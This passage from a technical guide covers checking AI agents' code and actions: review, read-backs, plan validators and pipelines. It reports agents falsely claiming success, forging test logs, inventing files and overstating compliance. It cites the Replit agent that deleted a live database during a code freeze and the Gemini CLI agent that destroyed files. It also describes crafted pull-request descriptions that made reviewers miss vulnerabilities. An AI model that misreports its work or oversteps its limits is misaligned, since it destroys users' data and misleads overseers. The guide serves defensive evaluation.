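|---|---|---|---|
| Property-based testing | Rules for every output and a generator of realistic inputs | Calculations, file formats, and conversions that can be reversed | Faults that break no stated rule, and inputs that the generator leaves out |
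| Comparison with a second program | A trusted program, or one that works in a different way | Rewrites, faster replacements, and moves to a new system | Mistakes that both programs share |
| Metamorphic testing | A known relation between outputs | Databases, search, simulations and language models, where nobody knows the right answer | Mistakes that preserve the relation |
| Planted faults | Tests that currently pass | A set of tests that will decide on many future changes | Missing features |
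| Known-answer checks of the checker | A right solution, an empty one and an unusual right one | Any program that accepts or rejects work automatically | Defects unlike the ones tried |
| Formal proof | A precise specification and someone able to judge it | Small pieces of code where one failure is very costly, such as payments or permissions | A wrong specification, false assumptions, and faults in the surrounding code |

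## Review by the same model, another model or a person

Most of the checks described so far run the code or put it through a verifier. In a review, the model that wrote the code, another model or a person reads the change and judges it. Reviewers can notice problems that tests miss, such as a misread request or a confusing design, but they can give only an opinion if they don't run anything.

### Asking the same model again

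Suppose the agent that wrote the faulty bill splitter gets the message "Check your work carefully." It still has the same request, code and tests, so if it misread "split equally" the first time, it will probably approve the code again. A failing run is more useful because it gives the agent a fact that conflicts with its reading of the request, such as three people splitting 100 cents and paying only 99.

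Huang and colleagues (2023) reported that models couldn't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside information, and Stechly and colleagues (2024) found similar limits when models checked their own plans. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes models that correctly stated a project's rules while planning, broke them in the code and then overstated how well they had complied. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve generated code, cites a survey that found that self-correction works mainly with reliable outside feedback.

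Newer results are a little more favourable to rereading. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), four models reviewed 174 pull requests, each of which had introduced a known bug. All four found more of the bugs when they criticized and revised their own reviews. GPT-5-mini gained 7 to 13 percentage points, depending on which model did the scoring, while GPT-5.2 gained 3 to 6, which could be chance. However, the models were reviewing other people's code, so they could not repeat a misreading they had made while writing it.

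A second pass may also be poor value. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger set of review tasks, CRBugBench. On it, a second pass over GPT-5.6-sol's reviews raised the share of bugs found by 1.4 to 3 percentage points and doubled the cost. Asking for a more comprehensive review from the start raised that share by about 5 points at a similar cost.

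Asking a model to find and fix problems can do harm when there are none. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents had to review and fix five pull requests that were already correct, with 25 runs per model. Claude Haiku 4.5 edited the code in 64% of its runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Claude Fable 5.1 edited it in 80% and deleted the new feature in the other 20%. When the agents also had the results of an outside checker, which found nothing to fix, they left the code alone in all 75 runs. Five pull requests are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but the unnecessary edits are a good reason to ask for a review without asking for changes.

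A model may not make full use of good outside feedback. *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that on reasoning tasks, models stopped improving before they reached the score that the feedback should have made possible. So after sending an agent the output of a failing run, it's worth repeating that run on the revised code.

Rereading is most useful when the agent already has the information it needs, as with Greenblatt's question about whether it had completed its instructions.

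### Judging whether the task is done

A second model doesn't share the first model's history, but it can still treat the first model's account as true. Advani studied this with records from τ²-bench. This successor to the customer-service benchmark in the previous section also grades agents by the final state of the database.

In the airline and retail tasks, agents falsely claimed success in nearly half of their failures. The share was 3% in the telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently. This suggests independent checks discourage false claims, but the telecom tasks may differ in other ways.

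Advani then asked five models to judge whether the agent had completed the task in each of 295 records. Advani measured how well their scores separated false successes from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, scoring 0.64 when the agent's closing message was removed and 0.58 when it was included. Giving Sonnet the full task specification didn't help.

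The judges relied heavily on confident language. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated failed tasks 0.27 to 0.36 points closer to complete when the record contained phrases such as "successfully updated" than when the agent admitted failure. An honest agent could therefore get a worse review than one that falsely claimed success.

A simple program that looked at words and word pairs caught 72% of the false successes when it flagged the most suspicious 10% of records, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the program's flags were false alarms, and it did much worse on a type of task it hadn't been trained on, so it is useful only for deciding which records a person should look at first.

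These judges are older models, and none could query the database. FaithDetector, which uses a newer model and a set procedure, was much better at the related task of comparing a report with its transcript. A narrow question may also make verdicts more consistent, as it seems to have done for Smyth and colleagues' judge, but consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

### How many bugs model reviewers find

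CRBugBench tests reviewers on 1,000 real changes from 98 open-source projects. Each change introduced a bug that people later confirmed and fixed, either during the original review or after the merge. An agent gets credit if it describes that bug in its top five comments. Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs, at an average cost of about $3 per review. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7%. Agents did considerably worse on two large private codebases, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project to find.

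The best systems that Pereira and colleagues tested found only about a third of the known bugs. Most of their models were older, and in the simpler setup the model saw only the changed lines, whereas the CRBugBench agents could search the whole project. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers security bugs. Eight recent models each found between 32.5% and 78.1% of 265 real vulnerabilities, and the eight together missed 23.

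Reviewers often find the right file but miss the bug. In CRBugBench, they opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In 68% of the missed vulnerabilities, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but described the wrong mechanism. For example, a caller in the program Wasmtime passed the wrong kind of table index. A general warning about limits on that call would point to the right line without explaining what to fix.

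The CRBugBench researchers calculate that people and the best agent would together find 82.1% of the bugs. About half the bugs are in the collection because a human reviewer caught them, so the researchers count all of those as found by people and add the 64.2% of the remaining bugs that Opus 5 found. The figure doesn't come from a test of people working with agents.

None of these detection rates measures how often reviewers object to correct code. Opus 5 made about six comments per change in CRBugBench, but a comment that doesn't match the known bug may still describe a real one. A reviewer whose comments are mostly useful can also miss most bugs. Pereira and colleagues found that 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but it detected only 8.1% of the known bugs.

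### What a rejection is worth

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured how often models accept buggy programs and how often they reject correct ones. The models had to judge, without running the code, whether a small program met a written requirement. On programs from HumanEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 2.44% of the buggy ones and rejected 26.2% of the correct ones.

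How much a rejection means depends on how common bugs were to begin with. This table applies those error rates to 1,000 programs:

| Buggy programs | Buggy and rejected | Correct but rejected | Share of rejections that are right | Buggy but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 257 | 7% | 0 or 1 |
| 100 | 98 | 236 | 29% | 2 |
| 500 | 488 | 131 | 79% | 12 |

If one program in ten is buggy, seven out of ten rejections are false alarms. Acceptance is much more informative, since only 2 of the 666 accepted programs are buggy.

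That second result probably won't carry over to real changes, where bugs are harder to find. If the reviewer rejects only 72 of the 100 buggy programs, the rate at which Opus 5 found bugs in CRBugBench, and still rejects 26.2% of the correct ones, it accepts 692 programs, of which 28, or 4%, are buggy. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two very different studies, but it shows how quickly missed bugs make an approval less reliable.

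Asking for more detail made the reviewers stricter. When Jin and Chen also asked for an explanation and a fix, Sonnet 4.5 accepted only 0.61% of the buggy HumanEval programs but rejected 36% of the correct ones. GPT-4o's false rejection rate rose from 26.2% to 73.2%. Across all the models, nearly half of the explanations for false rejections claimed broadly that the logic was wrong, often without a testable counterexample. Another 14% relied on a requirement the models had made up.

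### What maintainers would merge

People apply standards that neither tests nor bug counts capture. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, examined how much difference this makes. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests by METR's counts. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, without being told which patches were human-written.

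The maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches, so a rejection doesn't always mean the patch is bad. METR adjusts for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%. If maintainers approve a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

After this adjustment, the models' test scores were still 24.2 points higher on average than their maintainer scores, compared with 34.9 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for the inconsistency of human reviewers.

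With only 47 human patches, the 68% used in the adjustment could easily be off by 13 points in either direction, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

Maintainers could reject a patch because it failed to solve the problem, because it broke other code, or because of its quality, such as wordy code or disregard for the project's conventions. The rejections therefore also don't show that half the patches didn't work. METR charts the reasons without giving counts in its text, but The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as saying that basic functional errors account for "a meaningful chunk". Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more functional failures than its predecessor among patches that passed the tests, while more of Claude Opus 4's patches had problems only with quality.

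The models had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, whereas a human contributor normally could. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better. But METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made approval easier.

Missing tests were a major problem in METR's smaller study of August 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two other projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the tests. METR staff reviewed 15 of the patches and judged none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and one also had a functional fault. The reviewers estimated that it would take an average of 26 minutes to repair each of these four, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for a person to do one of the tasks from scratch.

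### How much people can review

There is much less evidence about how closely people read generated code in everyday work. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares pull requests by five coding agents. The share with review records ranged from 5.4% for Codex to 51.2% for GitHub's Copilot. A missing record doesn't prove that nobody read the code, because a developer may have read it before opening the pull request. Claude Code's pull requests had the longest median wait for a first human review, at 12.6 hours.

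Earlier research cited in CRBugBench found that people review large changes less effectively and make a smaller share of useful comments on them. Model reviewers also found fewer bugs as changes grew, so having a model review a large change doesn't solve the problem. Asking the agent for several small changes instead of one large one helps both kinds of reviewer.

A model's review comments don't necessarily save people time. In a controlled experiment that the researchers cite, expert developers with access to a model's review found more minor problems, but didn't find more of the serious ones or finish faster. In a company study of 4,335 pull requests, developers acted on many automated comments, but pull requests took longer to close on average.

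Dividing the review between people and models probably makes sense. In CRBugBench, people were relatively better at catching code that would be hard to maintain, and models at catching severe bugs. A person with an hour may do more good by checking whether the change fits the request and the project than by reading every line for slips.

### What to give a reviewer and what to ask for

A model reviewer can mistake the author's description of the code for evidence that it works. In a CRBugBench task from Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what the code was supposed to do.

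*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels such as "marked SAFE" changed how readily models reported problems more than how well they told good code from bad. In another, researchers repeatedly refined misleading pull request descriptions until automated reviewers missed 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities. A different study found that misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models, but it used only 100 samples.

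It is therefore safer to withhold the agent's work report and its description of the change, at least until the reviewer has reached a verdict. The reviewer should get:

- the original request, in the words of the person who made it
- the change itself, with access to the rest of the project
- the unfiltered output of the checks, and the resulting state where that matters, such as the database record for a booking

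Withholding the report isn't enough by itself, since removing the closing message helped Advani's best judge only slightly. Code comments can also mislead. *Trusting the Tool* found in one experiment that separating the code from unverifiable comments worked better than telling the model to distrust them.

The reviewer should also be able to run the code, and may need a reminder to do so. In CRBugBench, running code made up only 8% of the agents' actions. When Opus 5 did run a change to the video downloader yt-dlp on nine archived web pages, it found that the new code worked on only two of them.

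It is more useful to ask a reviewer for an input on which the code fails, the result that the request requires and the result that the code gives than to ask "Is this correct?" For the bill splitter, a reviewer could answer, "With 100 cents and three people, the shares must add up to 100, but they add up to 99." Anyone can run that case. If the code returns 33, 33 and 33, the bug is real no matter which model found it or how reliable that model usually is. If the shares add up to 100, the objection was wrong. A person still has to check the expected result against the request, because the reviewer may have invented a requirement.

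If the reviewer has to give a failing input and predict the failure, a quick test can check many of the false alarms in the base-rate example. The test also shows when a reviewer has found the right file but misunderstood the fault, because the predicted failure won't occur. If the reviewer can't produce a failing input, the result should be recorded as "no failing input found", along with the inputs it tried.

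Some valid objections can't be demonstrated with a failing input. Code can give the right answers and still be impossible to maintain, and a fault that depends on timing may not appear when someone tries to reproduce it. A person has to weigh those objections, preferably someone who knows the project.

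## Checking plans and commands by their effects

A reviewer can reject a faulty function before anyone uses it, but a command that moves files or changes a database takes effect as soon as it runs and may be impossible to undo. When an agent does this kind of work, some checks have to happen between steps.

### Preconditions and effects

Each step of a plan has preconditions, which must be true before it runs, and effects, which it should make true. A plan works only if the starting situation or an earlier step makes each precondition true. For example, copying files into a folder requires that the folder exists, so if it doesn't exist at the start, an earlier step must create it.

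A plausible plan can fail at any step whose precondition is false, and that step may then do something quite different from what the plan describes. For example, on Windows and Linux, a command that moves a file to "2026" normally puts it inside the folder of that name. If no such folder exists, the same command usually renames the file to "2026".

Suppose an archive asks an agent to move 240 scans from a folder called "inbox" to a new folder called "2026". A cautious plan copies the scans first and deletes the originals last:

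| Step | Precondition | Intended effect | Read-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create the folder | Nothing else has that name | The folder exists | List the parent folder |
| Copy the scans | The folder exists and has no files with the same names | 240 identical copies | Count the copies and compare their contents with the originals |
| Delete the originals | The comparison found no differences | Only the copies remain | List both folders |

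A read-back is a separate query, run after an action, that checks whether the intended state now exists. For the second step, a script can compare a fingerprint of each copy with that of its original. Counting the files isn't enough, because 240 empty files would also pass. The comparison isn't possible after an ordinary move command, because the originals are no longer in their old location.

### The folder that Gemini CLI didn't create

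In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager at a cybersecurity firm, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. According to Slashdot, he asked it to move the files from his coding experiments into a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". The agent correctly detected that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. It proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there, which was a reasonable plan.

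The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. Each move then overwrote the previously moved file, so only the last file survived. Gupta couldn't find the new folder, and the old one was empty. LatestLY reports that when he asked the agent to restore the files, it kept trying to move them back from the folder that didn't exist.

Gupta published his account as *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*. The agent wrote in its final message that the folder command had "likely failed silently" and that it had misread the later moves as successful. The model gave this explanation after the fact, so it needs checking like any other claim, but Gupta had looked for the folder himself and found it missing.

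Listing the new folder before the first move would have prevented the loss. Running the moves only if the folder command reported success might not have been enough, because a command can fail without giving an error. Copying the files instead of moving them would also have protected Gupta, since the originals would still have been there.

### The Replit database

In the same month, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with the coding agent from Replit, a company that hosts software projects. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports that the agent ran unauthorized commands and then deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software.

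Lemkin described the experiment in public posts as it happened. He wrote that the agent had invented data and misreported test results. After the deletion, the agent reported that a rollback couldn't restore the database. He tried one anyway, and it worked. If he had relied on the agent's report, he might have given up on recoverable data.

A read-back would have revealed this deletion but not prevented it. The check had to establish, before the command ran, which database it would affect and whether changes to that database were allowed. The agent deleted the data despite a written instruction to freeze the code, but the command would have failed if the agent's account had lacked permission to change the live database. Replit's chief executive said afterwards that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

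### What users report

Al Hasan and Biswas looked for similar incidents among 16,586 issues that users had filed on GitHub about 13 models and coding tools, including Claude Code. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and people confirmed 547 as safety failures. The researchers rated 326 of them high or critical, and 170 involved data loss. An incident could have several kinds of failure:

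| Kind of failure | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction or limit | 221 |
| Destroying data, code or files without permission | 134 |
| Getting around access controls | 100 |
| Claiming an action or investigation without evidence | 86 |
| Forging evidence, such as a test log | 53 |

In one incident, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code to a live system without modifying any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file, and the system wouldn't start. The agent then claimed that it had reverted the change and that `git diff`, which lists the changes to a project, showed none. The change was still there, and running the command would have shown it.

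In another case, an agent set up a database on Microsoft's cloud service for a dataset of only 35 megabytes. It chose an enterprise product at $375 a month and duplicated some other services. The developer found out six months later from a bill for $2,400, when about $30 would have been enough. A query would have confirmed only that the database existed, so the read-back also needed to cover effects nobody had requested, such as the monthly cost.

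More than 65% of the incidents occurred during bug fixing or setup and configuration. As Al Hasan and Biswas note, these are shares of reported incidents, not failure rates for each kind of task. They also conclude that letting an agent change a codebase significantly increases the likelihood of a serious failure. That is plausible, but their counts can't show it because they exclude tasks that went well. Bug fixing may be the most common category simply because people ask for it so often.

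Yang and colleagues note that Al Hasan and Biswas recommend tying an agent's status reports to command records, lists of changes and checks of the system's state (the read-back).

### Agents with broken tools

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured what agents do when a step can't succeed. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, they gave 11 models 200 tasks, each with a deliberate obstacle. For example, the agent had to answer a question from a file, but the tool for reading the file was broken. The prompts didn't pressure the agent to succeed or encourage it to make things up. A language model then judged whether each final answer disclosed the problem.

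| Obstacle | What counted as misreporting | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file reader was broken | Not mentioning the failure or the real source of the answer | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file didn't contain the answer | Not mentioning the gap or the real source | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one was in the same folder | Using the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
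| The agent had no tool to download the file | Not mentioning the failed download or the real source | 72.1% | 30–97.5% |
| The file to download didn't exist | Not mentioning this or the real source | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

In 45% of the tasks in the last row, the agent wrote the missing file itself and gave no hint that the contents were invented. A read-back that checks only whether the file exists would miss this. The person needs to compare the contents with the source, or at least open the link the file supposedly came from. GPT-5 often wrote such files too, but it labelled them as synthetic, so Guo and colleagues counted it as honest.

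The common habit of demanding a fixed answer format, such as one option from a list, makes this misreporting more likely. Many of the instructions did this, and removing the demand reduced the rate from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5 and from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi-k2. In a separate test, the researchers told three models not to guess and to report any problems, and the rates fell from 64–83% to 25–50%. These models are from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates may no longer apply.

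Guo and colleagues broke the tools in their test on purpose, and several other tests also use artificial conditions. *DecepEval* (2026) makes chosen tools fail whenever the agent uses them on a particular file or other resource. SPADE-Bench (2026) compares the plan an agent declares with the tool calls it then makes. Smyth and colleagues point out that it puts the agent under pressure and uses simulated tools. *AgentDecept* (2026) also adds pressure in simulated applications, but it includes matching tasks without the pressure so that researchers can measure the effect of the pressure.

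In OverclaimBench, a benchmark by Smyth and colleagues, agents had working tools and were under no pressure, yet they still wrote many misleading reports. Tests with deliberate obstacles can't show how often agents misreport their work in ordinary use, where most tools work most of the time.

Comparing a declared plan with the executed calls can also miss problems. Gupta's agent said that it would create a folder and move the files, and it ran commands to do that. The plan and the calls matched, so only checking the folder would have revealed the problem.

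### Why "success" is not a read-back

An exit status of 0 doesn't show that the result is what the plan needed. If the folder "2026" is missing, a command meant to move a scan into it can instead rename the scan to "2026" and still end with 0, because renaming a file is a valid operation. "Sent" from an email program may mean only that a mail server accepted the message, and "deployed" only that the hosting service accepted the new version. The old version may still be answering requests, as in the earlier case where an agent reported production as healthy.

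Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, measured how much a status message can mislead a model. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts that it could get only from a tool, such as the balance of a fictional bank account. The tool was a stub, a stand-in with a fixed reply, and the reply never contained a usable answer. What varied was whether the tool admitted the failure. The main results cover 688 questions, with 86 for each kind of reply:

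| Reply from the tool | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| Status "error": server error or timeout | 0% |
| Status "ok": reply cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| Status "ok": no data | 8.1% |
| Status "ok": the needed field is missing | 14.0% |
| Status "ok": value out of date or unavailable | 18.6% |
| Status "ok": value garbled | 23.3% |
| Status "ok": value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |

An answer counted as dishonest if it gave, without warning, a value that the reply didn't support, or if it gave a false reason for refusing. Repeating the unusable text, as in "The current balance is #Zx!!", also counted. A person would see that something was wrong with such an answer, so the highest rates probably overstate the danger to a human reader, though another program that received the text might not detect the problem.

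The zero for open errors seems to conflict with the results of Guo and colleagues, whose broken tools often returned error messages that agents then failed to report, but the tasks were very different. Sethi and colleagues asked for one fictional value from one tool, so the model had no other source for it. Guo and colleagues' agents often had a web search, a similar file or general knowledge to fall back on, and many had to fill in a fixed format. A clear error message seems to help a great deal in a simple lookup but may go unreported in a longer task.

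Sethi and colleagues also found a simple remedy. When they required the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer, dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. When they told the model to check the reply but gave it no way to declare failure, the rate was 6.5%. Adding the status line also helped in the standard prompts of three agent frameworks, although 6.1% of answers were still dishonest under the CrewAI framework's prompt. These results come mainly from one small model, with answers judged by a model from the same family.

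A status line is still the model's own statement, so it can't replace a read-back. But it's worth giving an agent an explicit way to report failure, either in a status line or as an extra option in a required format.

### Instructions that fail on larger cases

A read-back shows what one run did. But agents also write instructions for people or scripts to repeat, and these can fail on the real job even if they worked in a small trial.

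Suppose an agent writes instructions for gathering photographs from several camera folders into one. Someone tries them on three photographs from one camera, and all three are copied correctly. The real collection has 12,000 photographs from two cameras, both of which number their pictures from IMG_0001. If the copy command overwrites files without asking, one camera's pictures will replace many of the other's. The copying step was safe only if the destination folder had no file of the same name, which happened to be true in the trial.

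Longer plans are more likely to fail, even without a hidden precondition. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets every step of a 10-step plan right about 90% of the time. For a 100-step plan, that falls to about 37%, unless something catches the mistakes along the way.

*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024), by Stechly and colleagues, tested models on Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. Showing a model worked examples helped only when the examples closely resembled the problem, and the benefit faded as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, do better but still struggle with larger problems. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of ordinary Blocksworld problems, but only about 24% of larger ones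 that needed at least 20 steps.

Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported a similar collapse on larger puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks one at a time. Critics replied that some of these answers were too long to write out. With 15 disks, the shortest solution has 2^15 − 1 = 32,767 moves, but a program that prints them all needs only a few lines. All these models are more than a year old, and newer ones can probably handle larger puzzles.

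For a long, repetitive job, a short script is better than a list of thousands of steps, because a person can read the script and run it on problems of different sizes. Someone should test the script on a full copy of the data before using it on the original. If that isn't possible, the test should at least include awkward cases, such as an empty folder, two files with the same name and a disk with little space left.

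### Plan validators

For some tasks, a program called a plan validator can check a whole plan before anything runs. Someone first writes a formal model of the task, which lists the possible actions with their preconditions and effects. The validator starts with a description of the initial situation and goes through the plan one step at a time. If a step's precondition is false, it rejects the plan and reports which step failed. Otherwise it updates the situation with the step's effects and continues. At the end, it checks whether the goal is met.

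If the archive's plan copied the scans before creating the folder, the validator would reject it at the first step. This check requires no judgment, and a confident explanation from the model doesn't affect the result.

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati and colleagues argue for using language models in a loop where the model proposes a plan, outside checkers look for faults, and the model tries again with their criticism. They doubt that a model can reliably do the checking itself, which agrees with the evidence on self-review in the previous section. With a validator and up to 15 rounds, GPT-4 solved 82% of a set of Blocksworld problems. It solved only about 10% on a version that disguised the names of the actions and objects.

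Therefore, the loop may not find a plan, but any plan it accepts is valid according to the formal model. In the earlier calculation, extra attempts were dangerous because ordinary tests passed 10% of the wrong ones. A sound validator passes none, so 30 attempts are no riskier than one.

Most real tasks, however, have no formal model. Nobody has written down every precondition and effect for moving a company's website to a new host, and a harmful plan can pass the check if the model omits one. A language model can draft the formal model, but a person then has to check it. Some requirements, such as "don't annoy our customers", may be impossible to state precisely.

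Even with a good formal model, a validator checks only what should happen. It would probably have approved the plan that lost Gupta's files, because in a typical model, creating a folder always succeeds. The plan was fine, but the folder was never created.

This suggests a more modest approach for everyday work. A person lists the few preconditions that would make a risky step harmful if they were false, and a script tests each one on the real system just before the step. Checking that a folder exists or that a database isn't the live one takes one command and doesn't require a complete model of the task.

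### A procedure for risky commands

Suppose an agent has to delete 312 duplicate records from the archive's catalogue, which contains 48,000.

1. **Test the undo.** Make a backup, restore it to a separate database and confirm that all 48,000 records are there. Until someone has restored a backup, nobody knows that it works, and the Replit case shows that an agent's opinion about recovery can be wrong too.
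2. **Do a dry run.** Show what the command would do without doing it. Here, the agent runs the same selection but lists the records instead of deleting them. If the list contains 4,800 records, the selection is wrong. If it contains 312, a person should still look at some of them.
3. **Check the preconditions.** Just before the deletion, confirm that the connection leads to the right database, that changes are allowed and that the selection still finds the same 312 records. Someone may have edited the catalogue since the dry run.
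4. **Act.** Run only the approved command, with an account that has no permissions beyond those it needs.
5. **Read back with a separate query.** Count the records, which should now number 47,688. Then confirm that the 312 are gone and that one copy of each duplicated record remains. The total alone would also be right if the agent had deleted 312 of the wrong records.
6. **Stop on a mismatch.** If any result differs from what the plan predicts, run no further steps until someone understands why. An agent that tries to repair the problem at once may destroy evidence or the data needed for recovery.

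The read-back should come from a new connection to the database. Databases often let a program see its own changes before it has saved them permanently, so the same connection could show 47,688 records while everyone else still sees 48,000. For a website, the equivalent is to request the version number from the public address, using another machine. Some systems take a while to show a change, so the script can repeat the query for a fixed time, say five minutes, and treat the result as a mismatch if the change still hasn't appeared.

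Ideally, a script runs the queries and compares the results, because an agent that writes "47,688 records remain" may not have counted them. The script can also block the next step after a mismatch, which is more reliable than asking the agent to stop.

Few commands need all six steps. When an agent creates a folder, one directory listing is enough, because an empty folder does no harm and is easy to remove. But a backup can't recall an email or a payment, so a person should see the list of recipients or amounts before the agent sends anything.

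## Deciding when an automated pipeline may run

A pipeline is a series of steps that runs without anyone starting each one, usually on a schedule or whenever new data arrives. A company might have one that reads incoming invoices, enters them in the accounts and pays them. Even if every part has passed its checks, the company still has to decide whether the whole pipeline may run unattended, because small failure rates add up over many steps and runs, and often nobody is watching when something goes wrong.

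### A fixed program or a model on every run

A model can write a program that then runs without it, or it can do the work itself on every run, for example by reading each invoice and deciding what to enter. A fixed program normally gives the same output for the same input, so last month's tests still apply if nothing else has changed, but a model may handle the same invoice differently on another run.

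The choice also determines what someone has to recheck after a change:

| What changed | Fixed program | Model on every run |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as a new supplier or currency | Test a sample of the new inputs | Test a sample of the new inputs, several times each |
| Prompt | Nothing, unless someone uses it to rewrite the program | Rerun all the acceptance tests, even for a small rewording |
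| Tools, or the systems they connect to | Rerun the tests that use them and read back one real result | The same, and test what the model does when a tool fails |
| Model version | Nothing, until the new model edits the program | Rerun all the acceptance tests and start again with a small release |
| Program code | Rerun all the tests, old and new | The same, for the code around the model |

Rewording a prompt can change an agent's results. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite each task in the casual style of real users while keeping its meaning. On GAIA, a set of research tasks that involve web searches and files, several agents did markedly worse on the reworded tasks. Most of the agents handled tool failures, which the researchers caused deliberately, much better than they handled rewording.

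A newer model can also do worse. Toloka, a data company, reports that GPT-5.6 scored lower than GPT-5.5 on the company's own benchmark, with the same tasks, tools and visible settings. Toloka tested the models at different times, so something else in OpenAI's systems may have changed too. A pipeline's owner can't see such changes either, so it's worth rerunning a fixed set of cases regularly, even if nobody has changed the pipeline. Switching to a smaller model to save money needs particular care because Zhao and colleagues found that weaker models can pass nearly all the visible tests and still do much worse on held-out ones.

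All this makes a fixed program the better choice for any step that doesn't need judgment about each new input.

### Old tests after new changes

A fixed program can break again when somebody adds a feature. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents build a program and then extend it over three to eight stages, called checkpoints. One program starts as a tool for searching Python files and later has to handle other languages, search by code structure and correct what it finds. At each checkpoint, the agent gets its own earlier code but not the earlier conversation, and it never sees the tests. Under the strict standard, it solves a checkpoint only if the program passes all the new tests and all those from earlier checkpoints.

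The first edition had 20 problems with 93 checkpoints. According to TechRadar's *What AI coding benchmarks still miss about software quality*, the best agent solved 17.2% of them, and strict solve rates fell to 0.5% by the final checkpoint. The current edition has 36 problems with 196 checkpoints. The best agent, GPT-5.5, solved 14.8% of the checkpoints, and no agent solved every checkpoint of any problem.

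The standard is strict, since a single unusual case is enough to fail a checkpoint and an early mistake can carry over to all the later ones. GPT-5.5 passed all the tests of core features at 66.8% of the checkpoints. It passed all the new tests at about 55 checkpoints but failed at least one older test at 26 of those. Someone who tested only the latest feature would have accepted all 55 versions. Some of the 26 failures probably came from older features that had never worked, not from the latest change, but rerunning the old tests would have exposed them all.

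The code also became harder to work with. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240, and across all the agents, the last checkpoint cost 2.2 times as much as the first. When the prompt warned against such habits, GPT-5.5 wrote tidier code but solved only 9.2% of the checkpoints, compared with 14.8% without the warning. Tidy code still needs tests, because the researchers' measure of how much complexity was concentrated in a few large functions had almost no correlation with whether the next checkpoint passed.

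### Twenty steps in a row

As with the long plans in the previous section, small failure rates compound. If 20 independent steps each work 99% of the time, all 20 work in about 82% of runs (0.99^20).

If a check added after each step catches 90% of failures, a step fails unnoticed 0.1% of the time, and the chance that a run has no undetected failure is 0.999^20, or about 98%. Out of 1,000 runs, about 818 have no failures, 162 have only failures that the check catches, and 20 have at least one that it misses. The check doesn't make the steps more accurate, so somebody still has to repair those 162 runs.

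The 98% assumes that whatever causes a failure doesn't also make the check less likely to catch it. Suppose half of the failures come from an ambiguous date format that the check misreads in the same way. If it catches none of those and 90% of the others, it catches only 45% overall, and the chance of no undetected failure falls to 0.9945^20, or about 90%. This can easily happen when one model checks another's work because, as Rabanser and colleagues note, models often share training data and make related mistakes. They also warn that once one agent invents a fact, the agents that receive its output may treat it as established.

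When steps share a cause of failure, the 82% may be too low. If one run in 100 gets an unreadable scan that ruins every step, and nothing else goes wrong, 99% of runs succeed. But a shared cause can also make many runs fail at once. A pipeline with an average failure rate of 1% might work perfectly for three months and then get every invoice wrong for a day because a supplier changed its layout.

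### The same task several times

An overall success rate also hides how predictable an agent is. Take two agents that each handle 80% of refund requests correctly. One always succeeds on the same 80% of requests and always fails on the rest, while the other has an 80% chance on every request. If each request runs five times, they look very different:

| | Same 80% every time | 80% chance every time |
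|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
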